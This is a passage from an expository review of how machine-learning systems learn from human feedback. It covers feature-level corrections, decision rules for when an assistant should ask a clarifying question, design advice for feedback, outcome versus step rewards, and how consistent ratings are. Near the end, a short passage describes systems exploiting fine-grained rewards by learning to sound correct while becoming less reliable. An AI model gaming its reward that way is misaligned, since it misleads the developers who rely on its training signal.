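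For models such as neural networks, developers can get a similar effect without making copies by adding a training penalty that grows with the marked features' influence on the prediction. The model then learns to rely on those features less. With either method, the user has to recognise the bad reason in the explanation, which is easy when it is a sender's name but harder when the model relies on many weak clues at once.

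Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Right for the Wrong Scientific Reasons*, applied explanatory interactive learning to deep neural networks in plant research. The networks performed well, but partly by using misleading patterns in the dataset, and a scientist corrected their explanations. According to TU Darmstadt's *Trust in AI but not blindly*, the corrected system detected slightly less but did so for the right reasons. We can expect some loss if the test images contain the same misleading patterns as the training images, because using those patterns then improves detection. A developer who looked only at the detection rate would have judged the correction harmful.

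### Naming a feature that separates two examples

Discriminative feature feedback, which Dasgupta and three co-authors introduced in 2018, requires less of the user than checking a list of words. The program justifies each prediction by pointing to an earlier example with the same label. If the prediction is wrong, the user, called the teacher, gives the right label and names a feature that the new example has and the earlier one lacks. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) gives the example of a program that mistakes a horse for a zebra and points to a zebra it has seen before. The teacher replies that the new animal is a horse because it has no stripes.

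The original theory assumes that the examples fall into m groups. All members of a group have the same label, and for any two groups with different labels, some feature is true of every member of one and of no member of the other. The program does not know the groups or the features in advance. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) describes a version in which the program keeps a list of rules. Each new rule starts without conditions, so it covers every example, and each mistake adds a condition to it. If several rules cover an example, the program may use any of them. If none does, the program predicts the label of the first example it saw.

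Suppose there are three groups (fish, mammals and birds), and the first example is a halibut. Here is a sequence in which the program makes as many mistakes as it can.

| New animal | Wrong prediction | Teacher's correction | Change to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | Fish, like the halibut | Mammal: no gills | New rule: everything is a mammal |
| Sparrow | Mammal, like the dolphin | Bird: feathers | Mammals have no feathers |
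| Trout | Mammal, like the dolphin | Fish: gills | Mammals also have no gills |
| Robin | Fish, like the halibut | Bird: no gills | New rule: everything is a bird |
| Salmon | Bird, like the robin | Fish: gills | Birds have no gills |
| Horse | Bird, like the robin | Mammal: no feathers | Birds also have feathers |

Both rules cover the horse, and the program happens to use the one for birds. After these six mistakes, it classifies every animal in the three groups correctly. In general, it makes at most m(m − 1) mistakes. It never needs a rule for the first example's group, so it creates at most m − 1 rules. Creating a rule takes one mistake, and refining it takes at most m − 1 more, because each new condition permanently excludes at least one other group.

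This bound does not depend on the number of features, because the teacher picks out the ones that matter. The program would make at most six mistakes whether there were 20 recorded facts about each animal or 20 million. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020) proved in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* that any algorithm must make at least on the order of m² mistakes in the worst case.

The teacher, however, must do more than name a true difference between two examples. "It is bigger" may be true of a dolphin compared with a halibut, but it does not separate mammals from fish. The theory counts such an answer as an exception, along with wrong labels and unusual cases. Dasgupta and Sabato showed that treating each exception as its own group can require more groups than there are features, so the number of mistakes would again depend on the number of features.

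Sabato's algorithm instead deletes any rule that reaches m conditions, since only an exception can make a rule that long. With at most k exceptions, it makes at most m(m − 1) + mk mistakes. For ten groups and ten exceptions, that limit is 190 mistakes, compared with 2,220 for the algorithm from 2020 if the exceptions can all involve the same misleading feature.

Bar Oz and colleagues do without the assumption about groups. In their theory, a teacher is any pair of functions, one that labels every example and one that gives a separating feature for any two examples with different labels. The program knows only a set of possible teachers. They define a dimension, d, as the largest number of rounds in which an opponent could make every prediction wrong while still giving answers that fit at least one of these teachers. They prove that the best deterministic program makes exactly d mistakes in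 the worst case.

They also found a problem in which a program that receives only labels can be made to err forever, while one that also receives feature feedback errs at most once. Each example is an infinite list of yes-or-no properties, and one hidden property determines the label. With labels alone, an opponent can choose each new example so that infinitely many of the remaining candidate properties are consistent with either label, and can therefore always declare the prediction wrong. With feature feedback, the program predicts "no" every time and points to an example that has none of the properties. The first time this is wrong, the teacher has to name a property that distinguishes the two examples, and in this problem the teacher always names the one that determines the label.

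A teacher's mistakes can lead a program to make more mistakes here than in learning from labels. If the teacher errs in up to k rounds, a program can keep its own mistakes to (k + 1)d + k, and for some problems no program can guarantee fewer than (k + 1)d − k − 2. With d = 10 and k = 100, these limits are 1,110 and 908. In ordinary learning from labels with the same d and k, the best guarantee is 100 plus a constant multiple of about 42. The effect of the teacher's mistakes varies between problems, and Bar Oz and colleagues leave open which properties of a problem determine it.

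### What detailed corrections cost

A person who corrects explanations has to understand them first. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* recommends that developers find ways of interacting that reduce users' mental load, and Tegen and colleagues warn that people's feedback is less dependable when that load is high. Kulesza and colleagues found no sign that editing words felt like more work than labelling, but their participants worked with only two familiar topics for half an hour.

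Detailed feedback can also displace simpler feedback. In the same experiment, people with the full program, who could edit words, labelled an average of 47 messages, and three of them labelled none. Everyone in the other group labelled at least 56. Labels were very valuable once the classifier used all the words, so the editing tools may have drawn people away from the more useful task.

People also expect their effort to have a visible and proportionate effect. In the 2008 email experiment by Stumpf and colleagues, 37% of participants complained that the program learned too little from their corrections, and 28% that it changed too much. The program highlighted in red every email whose predicted folder had changed, and a small adjustment to one keyword could turn most of the inbox red. Seven participants wanted a better way to make the program unlearn something. Kulesza and colleagues cite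 Yang and Newman's study of learning thermostats, in which people gave less feedback when the device seemed to disregard it.

Corrections may also become harder to obtain as a system improves. In the 2007 study, some students got through fewer emails when the rule-based program was more accurate. Stumpf and colleagues suggest that errors are harder to spot in a program that is usually right, and that beyond some level of accuracy, users may decide further corrections are not worth the effort.

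## Deciding when to ask and who starts the exchange

If people stop correcting a system once the effort outweighs the benefit, a system that asks questions should weigh the user's effort against the benefit before it interrupts. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out a way to calculate this, using LookOut, a program that worked with Microsoft's email and calendar software. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule an appointment. It could then fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

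### Comparing acting, asking and doing nothing

In Horvitz's method, each option has two utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, one for when the user wants the service and one for when they don't. Here are some invented values.

| What LookOut does | Appointment wanted | Appointment not wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Fills in an appointment | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Asks | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Does nothing | 0.3 | 1.0 |

If p is the probability that the user wants an appointment, the expected utility of an option is p times its first value plus (1 − p) times its second. That gives 0.2 + 0.8p for acting, 0.6 + 0.3p for asking and 1 − 0.7p for doing nothing. Doing nothing is best when p is below 0.4, asking is best between 0.4 and 0.8, and acting is best above 0.8.

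These thresholds depend on the user's situation. Unwanted windows and questions are more disruptive when the user is concentrating on another task. If this disruption lowers the 0.2 and 0.6 in the table by 0.2 each, LookOut should stay silent until p reaches 0.5. For a user in a hurry, a missed appointment is worse, so LookOut should step in at a lower probability.

The rule is simpler for a system that must act and only chooses whether to ask before acting on its best guess. Suppose an error carries a penalty of 10, a question carries a penalty of 1, and the answer always reveals the right action. If the guess is right with probability p, the average penalty is 10(1 − p) for acting without asking and 1 for asking. The system should therefore ask whenever p is below 0.9. At p = 0.8, acting without asking has an average penalty of 2, twice that of asking.

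A system should ask the user when p, its probability of being right without asking, is below 1 − q/L, where q is the penalty for asking and L is the penalty for an error. If L is 10 and the user is busy, so that q rises from 1 to 3, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.7. If the two penalties are equal, the system should never ask.

Unreliable answers also lower the threshold. If following the answer leads to the right action with probability r, the expected loss from asking is q + L(1 − r), and the threshold becomes r − q/L. If answers are right 95% of the time, the system should ask only when its confidence is below 0.85, or below 0.65 if the user is busy.

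Designers can also make errors less harmful. When LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. If such a design halves the harm of an error to 5, the threshold for asking falls from 0.9 to 0.8.

People seem to weigh uncertainty and the seriousness of a mistake in a similar way, though less precisely. In *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 120 people imagined requests such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated themselves about 20 points more likely to ask which cabinet when there were two instead of one, but a third made no further difference. They were also more likely to ask when a mistake, such as breaking down the wrong door, would be serious, but this effect was much smaller.

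### The probability the rule needs

The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate for each decision. Suppose an assistant's first guess would be right on 80 of 100 requests, with the same penalties of 10 for an error and 1 for a question. If it would be right on 48 of 50 easy requests and 32 of 50 hard ones, it should act on the easy ones and ask about the hard ones. The two errors would add 20 and the 50 questions would add 50, for a total penalty of 70. But if it would be right on 40 of each 50, it should ask about all 100, for a total of 100. Acting on the supposedly easy half would then produce ten errors and raise the total to 150.

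An overall rating would not help a developer choose between these policies, even if it matched the assistant's accuracy perfectly, because the accuracy is 80% in both cases. Feedback on single decisions can show the difference. A developer can collect all the decisions to which the assistant gave a probability of about 0.95 and count how many were right. If only 80% were, the assistant should treat its 0.95 as 0.8 and ask. Adjusting probabilities to match observed accuracy in this way is called calibration. An assistant that asks only when it is unsure will get no answers about its confident decisions, so it also needs users to correct its errors, or it needs to ask occasionally about a decision picked at random.

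LookOut collected feedback on individual decisions without asking users for it. Horvitz first trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. It then stored each new message as relevant if the user opened the calendar within a set time. It also recorded how long users spent on a message before scheduling. They spent longer on longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut could delay its offer to help until they had probably finished reading.

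### Learners that ask, and learners that wait

A question from LookOut helps with the message on the screen. When a learner asks for a label, the benefit comes later, and the person answering may have had other plans for the lesson. Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, studied this with 24 people and a humanoid robot called Simon. The participants taught Simon to recognise arrangements of two paper shapes, such as a "house" with a pink triangle above a square. There were 552 possible arrangements, and Simon chose its questions by query by committee. Each participant taught four concepts, one in each of these modes:

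- Simon never asked anything.
- Simon asked about a new arrangement after every example.
- Simon asked only after an example that taught it nothing, or once over 80% of the possible arrangements would teach it nothing.
- Simon asked only when the teacher invited questions.

When Simon never asked questions, only six of the 24 participants taught it exactly the right concept. All three modes with questions gave significantly better results. The differences between those three were not significant, so it apparently didn't matter who decided when Simon asked.

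Given a choice between the last two modes, two-thirds of participants preferred Simon to wait for an invitation. Some found the constant questions easy because they no longer had to think, while others felt bombarded. Amershi and colleagues emphasise the complaints, quoting participants who said they would "turn their brain off", and mention similar findings by Guillory and Bilmes for a film recommender. They conclude that users are not always willing to act as oracles. But participants rated constant questions as more enjoyable than none, and they answered a larger share of Simon's questions in that mode than in the other two. Many of the questions they ignored in the third mode would have taught Simon nothing.

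The experiment's design makes the comparison with silence less certain. Everyone taught the silent Simon first, so practice may explain some of the later improvement. Each mode was also paired with a particular concept, and some participants found certain concepts more intuitive than others.

Simon's questions also affected how well people judged its progress. After each session, participants estimated the percentage of future arrangements that Simon would identify correctly. They overestimated its accuracy when it never asked questions and underestimated it, by a smaller margin, when it did. Because of this underestimate, they often kept teaching after Simon had learned the concept, and the questions did not save a significant amount of time.

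### Rare cases that the learner does not know it misses

Simon could list every possible arrangement, so it could always find one it was unsure about. Most learners can't do this, and they may never ask about a category they have hardly seen. Suppose 1,000 messages are sorted by length, and the ten a user wants are consecutive. A program that can only ask for labels may need about 100 questions to find one of the ten. If the user points to one, the program can find the first and last by repeated halving, with at most ten questions for each.

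Attenberg and Provost (2009), in *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, faced this problem when building classifiers to keep advertisements off pages with hate speech or pornography. Depending on the category, such pages might be one in 10,000 or one in 10 million. As an alternative, they studied having people search for examples of each category, for instance with a search engine.

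They compared the two approaches on six collections of text in which the rare category made up from about one in 20 to one in 200 documents. Searching for equal numbers of rare and common examples improved the classifiers much faster than uncertainty sampling did. On one collection of newsgroup posts, uncertainty sampling improved the classifier at first, then stalled for a long time. The classifier had assigned whole groups of rare posts to the common category with high confidence, so uncertainty sampling did not select them for labeling. In another test, with one rare page for every 10,000 common ones, uncertainty sampling could not reliably find even one rare page in 10,000 labels.

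Finding an example may take longer than labelling one. On the newsgroup posts, searching and uncertainty sampling gave about the same improvement for the same money when a search cost eight times as much as a label. In practice, Attenberg and Provost could buy several hundred rare pages at about twice the price of a label each. At the break-even price, starting with searches and switching to uncertainty sampling when the improvement slowed down was better than using either method alone.

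However, these experiments simulated searches by drawing from documents that already had labels. Real people might find only the most obvious examples, or those a search engine ranks highly, so the advantage of searching could be larger or smaller than reported.

Examples that users choose are also a poor basis for measuring accuracy. *Tradeoffs in sampling and search for early stage interactive text classification* describes simulated sessions in which search gave a classifier a good start on rare categories, but the non-random choice of examples made it harder to estimate performance without bias. If users mostly report errors, for example, errors will make up a far larger share of their reports than of the system's output. A developer who wants to know the error rate also needs judgements on a random sample.

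### Language models that ask for clarification

Language models have made the choice between asking and acting much more common, because people give them short requests for complicated tasks. For example, a request to book a flight to London leaves out the budget and the preferred time of day. One question rarely settles every such detail, so an assistant has to estimate how much a partial answer would help. That benefit, called the value of information, is the expected result after hearing the answer minus the expected result of acting now.

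Suppose only one of three flights would suit the user, and the assistant gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of being the right one. The right booking is worth 10 and a wrong one is worth nothing, so booking the first flight immediately is worth 5 on average. If the first flight leaves in the morning and the others in the afternoon, the assistant could ask which the user prefers. Half the time the answer will be "morning", and the booking will be worth 10. Otherwise the second flight has a probability of 0.6, and booking it is worth 6 on average. Asking therefore raises the average from 5 to 8, and is worthwhile if its drawbacks amount to less than 3. A question about the user's favourite meal would be worth nothing if no answer could change the booking.

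In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated these probabilities and simulated the user's possible answers. The program asked the question with the highest value if that value exceeded the penalty for asking. In one test, it had to identify animals, worth 1 each, and diagnose illnesses, worth 10 each. A fixed confidence threshold treats both tasks alike, but if the answer would settle the matter, a question with a penalty of 0.05 is worth asking up to a confidence of 0.95 for an animal and 0.995 for an illness.

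Across four tasks, the method matched or beat the best of several tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. It did worse when the penalty for asking questions was high. In the mixed test, with a penalty of 0.20 per question, it scored −0.96, while asking nothing would have scored 0. The models' probabilities were fairly well calibrated for animals but less so for illnesses. Since the rule depends on those probabilities, feedback on individual diagnoses could improve its decisions.

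An assistant can also act first and let the user correct the result. With the earlier values, if a correction reduces the penalty for an error from 10 to 2, asking is worthwhile only when the assistant's probability of being right is below 0.5. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes such corrections in its method, REVOIR. When simulated users could correct its answers to ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked less and needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods in the comparison. On household tasks, where it could not rely on corrections, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask, and it asked about a fifth as many questions.

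More reasoning alone did not produce the same judgement. Above low reasoning effort, GPT-5.4-mini asked for very few clarifications, and its answers did not consistently improve. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model spent the extra effort trying to write a better answer instead of considering whether it had understood the question.

Training can improve the questions a model asks. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) removed up to 15 details from descriptions of photographs and trained a small language model to recover them by questioning a simulated user. They rewarded the model for the share of missing details that appeared in its final description. With the same number of questions, the trained model recovered 78% of the details and the untrained one 28%. Without questions, both recovered about 14%, so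 training had improved the model's questions rather than its ability to guess.

In a study with 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained model helped participants match a target image more closely, with fewer questions and in less time. Participants chose when to end the questions. When the model controlled the stopping point in the simulations, it stopped too early and recovered 7–13 percentage points fewer details.

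Getting an assistant to ask often is easy, but a good assistant also has to recognise when instructions are complete. The trained assistant in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases, vague and complete. Other methods with similar rates of asking differed substantially in how often they judged this correctly. Users must also be able to answer the questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that a model trained to favour relevant, answerable questions about software tasks matched GPT-5's results with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

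In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), coding agents asked more often as it became less clear which system an instruction referred to. But when its purpose became less clear, one agent's rate of asking rose from 30% to 63% and then fell to 50% at the vaguest level. The software around a model may also affect how often it asks. Another model asked three times as often in OpenAI's Codex software as in an alternative called OpenCode. The paper suggests that an explicit tool for asking the user may explain the difference.

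### Guidance on volunteered and requested feedback

Systems ask clarifying questions before producing an output, but developers also want feedback afterwards, to evaluate the system or train the next version. The benefit of this later feedback is spread over many decisions, and the person who gives it may see little of that benefit. Suppose an error is 10 times as bad as having to answer a question. If one answer reduces the expected number of errors in the next 1,000 requests by 0.2, the question is worth asking, because the expected benefit is twice the burden of answering.

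Microsoft has published separate design advice for feedback that users volunteer and feedback that the system requests. For volunteered feedback, it recommends a control on every output if people can judge each output separately. Users can then report a problem when they notice it, but people with moderate views may stay silent, as with any optional rating.

Asking users for feedback is suitable when a permanent feedback control would be impractical or dangerous, as in a car, or when developers need opinions on a particular feature or from a particular group. Microsoft advises designers to decide how often to ask and to consider rotating requests among groups of users. The main risks are interrupting people at a bad moment and biasing the results through the choice of which outputs to ask about or which users to ask.

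Under both sets of advice, feedback can be anything from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a written comment, and users should know which output they are judging. The advice on requests doesn't include a formula for how often to ask, and the right frequency will depend on the costs in Horvitz's rule.

Google PAIR's *Feedback + Control* recommends making few requests for feedback and letting users dismiss them easily. It also warns that users and models may interpret the same feedback differently. For example, someone who asks for more videos like the last one may want videos about parenthood, while the model registers a preference for the video's creator. The guide advises developers to explain what feedback will change and when, with messages such as "Your next run recommendation won't include hills". Developers can promise this only if the user's feedback was specific enough to mention hills.

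## What a single score can carry

A star rating records one of a few values and no details, which limits how much a developer can learn from it. Information is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits.

Identifying which 18 of the 90 photos the face detector got wrong therefore takes log₂ C(90,18), or about 62 bits of information. One answer on a seven-point scale carries at most log₂ 7, or 2.8 bits, and the sum of three such answers carries at most 4.2 bits. Marking every photo right or wrong gives 90 answers of up to one bit each, which is enough to identify the errors.

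In practice, answers carry less than the maximum because people don't use all seven points equally. If 40% of users answer 5, 40% answer 6, and 10% each answer 4 and 7, each answer carries at most 1.7 bits. Part of that will reflect the users' moods and habits instead of the system.

At 2.8 bits each, 22 answers could in principle carry 62 bits. But when 22 people rate the same program as a whole, they all answer the same question, so their answers mostly repeat each other. Scores can locate errors only if they cover different sets of outputs. Suppose someone counts one error among photos 1 and 2, one among photos 2 and 3, and two among all three. Together, the counts show that the errors are in photos 1 and 3, which no single count could show.

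### From a score to a change in the model

A system that learns from ratings usually gets bandit feedback, a score for the one output it showed and nothing about the outputs it didn't show. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler finds out only what the chosen machine pays. A common way to learn from such scores is the policy gradient:

θ ← θ + η (R − b) ∇ log π(y|x)

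Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives output y for input x. R is the score, b is a baseline such as the average score, and η sets the size of the change. The gradient, ∇ log π(y|x), is the direction of change in θ that raises the probability of y fastest. The change makes an output more likely if it scores above the baseline and less likely if it scores below.

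The program that files customers' messages into three folders gives one message the probabilities in the second column below, files it under billing and gets a thumbs-down. The message belongs in "other". If the program has one adjustable number per folder, the third column shows the update for a score of 0, a baseline of 0.5 and η = 1. The last column shows the update with the same step size when the user supplies the right label.

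| Folder | Before | After a thumbs-down | After the label "other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Technical | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Other | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.46 |

After the thumbs-down, the probability of "technical" rises more than that of the correct folder, because the program had already assigned it a higher probability. The score doesn't show which of the two is better.

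In a longer output, credit assignment becomes a problem as well. A chatbot writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

∇ log π(y|x) = Σ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The update multiplies every term of this sum by the same number, R − b. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) describe this in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* for GRPO, a widely used version that calculates the baseline from several answers to the same prompt. If a summary has three accurate sentences and a fourth with a wrong date, a thumbs-down counts equally against every token in all four.

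With enough scores, these undeserved penalties tend to cancel out, because accurate sentences also appear in summaries that users like. Longer outputs require more scores. Suppose an answer involves ten independent choices, each good half the time, and its score is the number of good ones. Getting one particular choice right raises the average score by 1, while the other nine make the score vary with a standard deviation of 1.5. A developer needs about 144 scored answers for the estimated effect of that choice to be four times its standard error. With 100 choices, the standard deviation is about 5 and the developer needs about 1,600, but can use the same scores to assess every choice.

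### What many scores can reveal together

A program that estimates the effects of all ten choices at once needs far fewer scores. If the scores are exact, 11 suitably varied answers are enough, for the same reason that three counts were enough for three photos.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, developed this idea into a general result. They compared outcome supervision, in which the learner sees only the total reward for a finished sequence of steps, with process supervision, in which it sees a reward for every step. Their method turns the first kind of data into the second:

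1. Split the scored sequences into two halves.
2. On the first half, find the reward function whose step rewards add up most closely to the observed totals, by least squares.
3. Use this function to fill in a reward for every step in the second half.
4. Train the system on the second half with any method designed for step-by-step rewards.

They prove that the extra error from having only totals is at most a constant times

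H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n)

where H is the number of steps, n is the number of scored sequences, |R| is the number of reward functions under consideration and δ is the permitted probability that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage, which is how well the data include the steps that the new system will take. To keep this bound the same when sequences become twice as long, a developer needs eight times as many scores. This is the sense in which learning from outcomes is no harder "up to polynomial factors" in length. If the number grew exponentially, each added step would multiply it again.

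Jia and colleagues prove that a learner that sees only totals can learn from data that cover the individual steps, even if they don't cover whole sequences. Suppose the data come from a program that chose between two options at random at each of 20 steps, and the new system always takes the first option. The new system makes each choice twice as often as the old program did, but it produces its particular sequence of 20 choices about a million times as often. If the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices, C is 2 instead of about a million.

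They conclude that if outcome supervision performs worse in practice, the likely cause is the algorithms, not a lack of information in the scores. This is a strong argument against dismissing coarse feedback, but it holds only under several conditions. The total has to be the sum of the step rewards, and the right reward function has to be among those the learner considers. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an essay may not work like a sum, since one invented quotation can spoil an otherwise good essay. The data also have to cover every policy the learner might end up with. If users have only rated polite answers, their scores can't show how they would rate rude ones.

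Coverage is especially hard to achieve for chatbots because the situation at each step includes everything the chatbot has written so far. Unless the analysis groups similar texts together, covering the last step is as hard as covering the whole answer. This weakens the guarantees for single scores and the usual guarantees for step-by-step feedback, since both need the same coverage.

A system that collects its own data as it learns may also need many more samples if it gets one score for the whole outcome instead of feedback on each step. Someone opening a lock with six number wheels may need a million attempts if the only feedback is whether it opens, but at most 60 if each wheel clicks at the right digit. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) proved that outcome scores are sufficient for efficient learning when coverability, a measure of the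 problem's complexity, is small. But they also constructed a two-step problem in which the number of samples needed grows exponentially with d, the number of dimensions of the reward function. With a reward for each step, known algorithms need only about d²/ε² samples to get within ε of the best result.

Chen and colleagues also found that a learner can get stuck if it first fits a reward model to the totals and then plans with it, because its planned actions never produce the data that would correct the model. Their algorithm avoids this by estimating the rewards and the value of future actions together.

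### Scoring answers or steps in mathematics

The best-known experiment on this question, published two years before these proofs, found a clear advantage for step-by-step feedback. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of reward model to judge solutions to competition mathematics problems written by a version of GPT-4. One was trained only on whether each solution reached the right final answer. The other was trained on about 800,000 human labels on individual steps, and it scored each solution by the estimated probability that every step was correct.

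The researchers had each reward model pick the best of many solutions to the same problem. The step-trained model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. The outcome-trained model did only slightly better than choosing the most common answer. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the step-trained model picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained model.

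These two models were trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison with smaller models. They used the large step-trained model in place of human labellers and gave the small models the same solutions with different kinds of label. Step labels again gave significantly better results at every amount of data. Labels based only on the final answer did worst, partly because they reward solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

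The step labels in this experiment ended at the first mistake. For a correct solution, both kinds of supervision therefore gave the same information, that every step was right. For a wrong solution, the step labels also located the first error. This added at most 3.3 bits of information in a ten-step solution, but it made a substantial difference.

However, Lightman and colleagues tested only how well reward models chose between finished solutions. They did not use the reward models to train the model that wrote the solutions. They also cite a 2022 study by Uesato and colleagues in which both kinds of supervision led to similar final performance on primary-school mathematics.

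Since then, researchers have found ways to get step-level judgements from outcome labels. One is to run a system many times from just before a step and many times from just after it. If it reaches the right answer in six of ten attempts before the step and three of ten after, the step scores −0.3. Jia and colleagues proved that such differences are valid step rewards, whereas using the success rates themselves can lead to a worse system. But the method takes a lot of computation, and a system sometimes recovers from a wrong step, so the score can miss the error. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that automatic step labels can still be worse than human ones, although keeping only the labels that several methods agree on makes them more reliable.

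Fan and colleagues used a simpler approach, in which a language model reasoned about a solution, labelled each step and then judged whether the final answer was right. The reward depended only on its judgement of the final answer. Training on 3,200 solutions raised a four-billion-parameter model's score from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100 on a test of finding the first wrong step. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on the human labels from 2023 scored 56.5, but it was an older model that gave scores without reasoning first, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

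A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per judgement, far too little to specify where the errors are. It was enough here because the model could already find many of them, and the reward only had to reinforce reasoning that found them reliably. When Fan and colleagues removed the reasoning from a similar model, training raised its score by only 0.7 points instead of 13.9. A weaker model got better at judging final answers but eventually got worse at judging the steps.

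The method also helped less on tasks where steps were less closely linked to outcomes, such as web research and customer service. On these tasks, the four-billion-parameter model located the first error in 49.1% of cases after training, up from 43.7%. Failures there often come from an omission, such as not gathering enough evidence, so no individual step is clearly wrong.

Step rewards still have an advantage in some settings. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a very small model, with half a billion parameters, on primary-school word problems. It solved 63.7% of the test problems when they rewarded the share of steps that matched a worked solution, and 53.8% when they rewarded only the final answer. But the step-trained model wrote longer and more contradictory solutions. In a sample of 45, its reasoning was valid in 10, compared with 18 for the outcome-trained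 model. A model trained with a reward based 90% on steps and 10% on the answer reasoned validly in 27 and solved 61.1% of all test problems.

Finer rewards can also give a system more to exploit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if a reward model favours plausible-looking steps, the system may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. *VeriGate* (2026) says that a final-answer check is hard to cheat if the checker is trustworthy, whereas a learned judge of steps can be biased. Many researchers therefore combine final-answer checks with step rewards. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still uses the human step labels from 2023, with three outcome-labelled examples for each step-labelled one.

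Developers can't assume that these results carry over to user ratings. A user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down is less dependable than a program's check of the answer to a mathematics problem, which gives the same result every time.

### How consistent ratings are

In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues had 90 people watch clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half of them rated each three-second clip as good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. The researchers did not tell participants that the second 100 of the 200 clips repeated the first 100.

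People who could only choose good or bad gave the same answer the second time for 76.3% of clips. On the 0–10 scale, the two ratings matched exactly for 25.2% of clips, differed by at most one point for 58.2% and by at most two points for 77.7%. Yu and colleagues conclude that numerical ratings are about as consistent as good-or-bad ratings if small differences don't matter. This is hard to judge, though, because someone answering at random would agree with themselves 50% of the time with two options, and about 40% of the time within two points on the 0–10 scale.

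Ratings also drifted during the half-hour session. Although the robot's behaviour was identical in both halves, 15 of the 45 people rating with thumbs and 27 of the 45 rating with numbers used their scale significantly differently in the second. Differences between people were even larger. The average participant's pattern of ratings differed significantly from those of 58% of the others among people using thumbs, and 84% among people using numbers.

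A developer can correct for some of this by interpreting each rating relative to the person's other ratings. Yu and colleagues sorted each person's numbers into a positive and a negative group. They put each new rating in whichever group kept the two furthest apart and weighted it by its position there. They then trained a separate robot controller on each participant's ratings and compared the rewards the controllers earned, which could range from −50 to 14. Controllers trained on the adjusted numbers earned 4.2 points more on average than those trained on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and 5.1 more than those trained on the original numbers, so the longer scale was useful only after the adjustment.

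Such adjustments can also remove real differences. If one user's ratings average 8 and another's average 4, the second user may be stricter or may have received worse answers. The researchers in the robot study could distinguish between these explanations because everyone saw the same clips, but this is harder with a chatbot because users ask different questions.

### How many bits a rating really carries

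A longer scale raises the theoretical limit, but people may not be able to use the extra points consistently. Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), in *How Many Bits Per Rating*, estimated the real amount of information from cases in which people had rated the same film twice. They used mutual information, the average amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(R₁; R₂) = Σ P(r₁, r₂) log₂ [P(r₁, r₂) / (P(r₁) P(r₂))]

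R₁ and R₂ are the two ratings, and the sum runs over all pairs of values. If the two ratings are connected only through the person's opinion of the film, one rating can't reveal more about the other than it reveals about that opinion. So the mutual information between the ratings is a lower bound on how much a rating reveals about the opinion.

| Scale | Theoretical maximum | Estimated bits per rating | Estimated bits per second |
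|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1.00 | 0.423 | 0.108 |
| 6 points | 2.58 | 0.825 | not estimated |
| 10 points | 3.32 | 0.813 | 0.188 |

Kluver and colleagues found that going from a two-point rating scale to a six-point one nearly doubled the information in a rating, but going from six points to ten added nothing. Their estimates imply that a thumbs up or down takes about 3.9 seconds and a rating out of ten about 4.3 seconds, so the time saved by using thumbs didn't make up for the lost information. They also found that coarse ratings led to less useful predictions for users.

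These figures come from earlier datasets, and the per-second estimate combines two separate studies. The method assumes that people's opinions stay the same and that they don't remember their first rating. If they remember it, the two ratings will agree more often and the estimate will be too high.

The same formula gives a similar result for the robot study. If the people giving thumbs had used good and bad equally often, 76.3% agreement would correspond to only 0.21 bits per thumb.

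The number of people who respond also matters. By the film estimates, a thumbs-up button collects as much total information as a ten-point scale if it gets 1.9 times as many ratings, so a developer who expects the button to triple the response rate might reasonably choose it. However, this comparison applies only to information about people's opinions of each film, not to locating faults.

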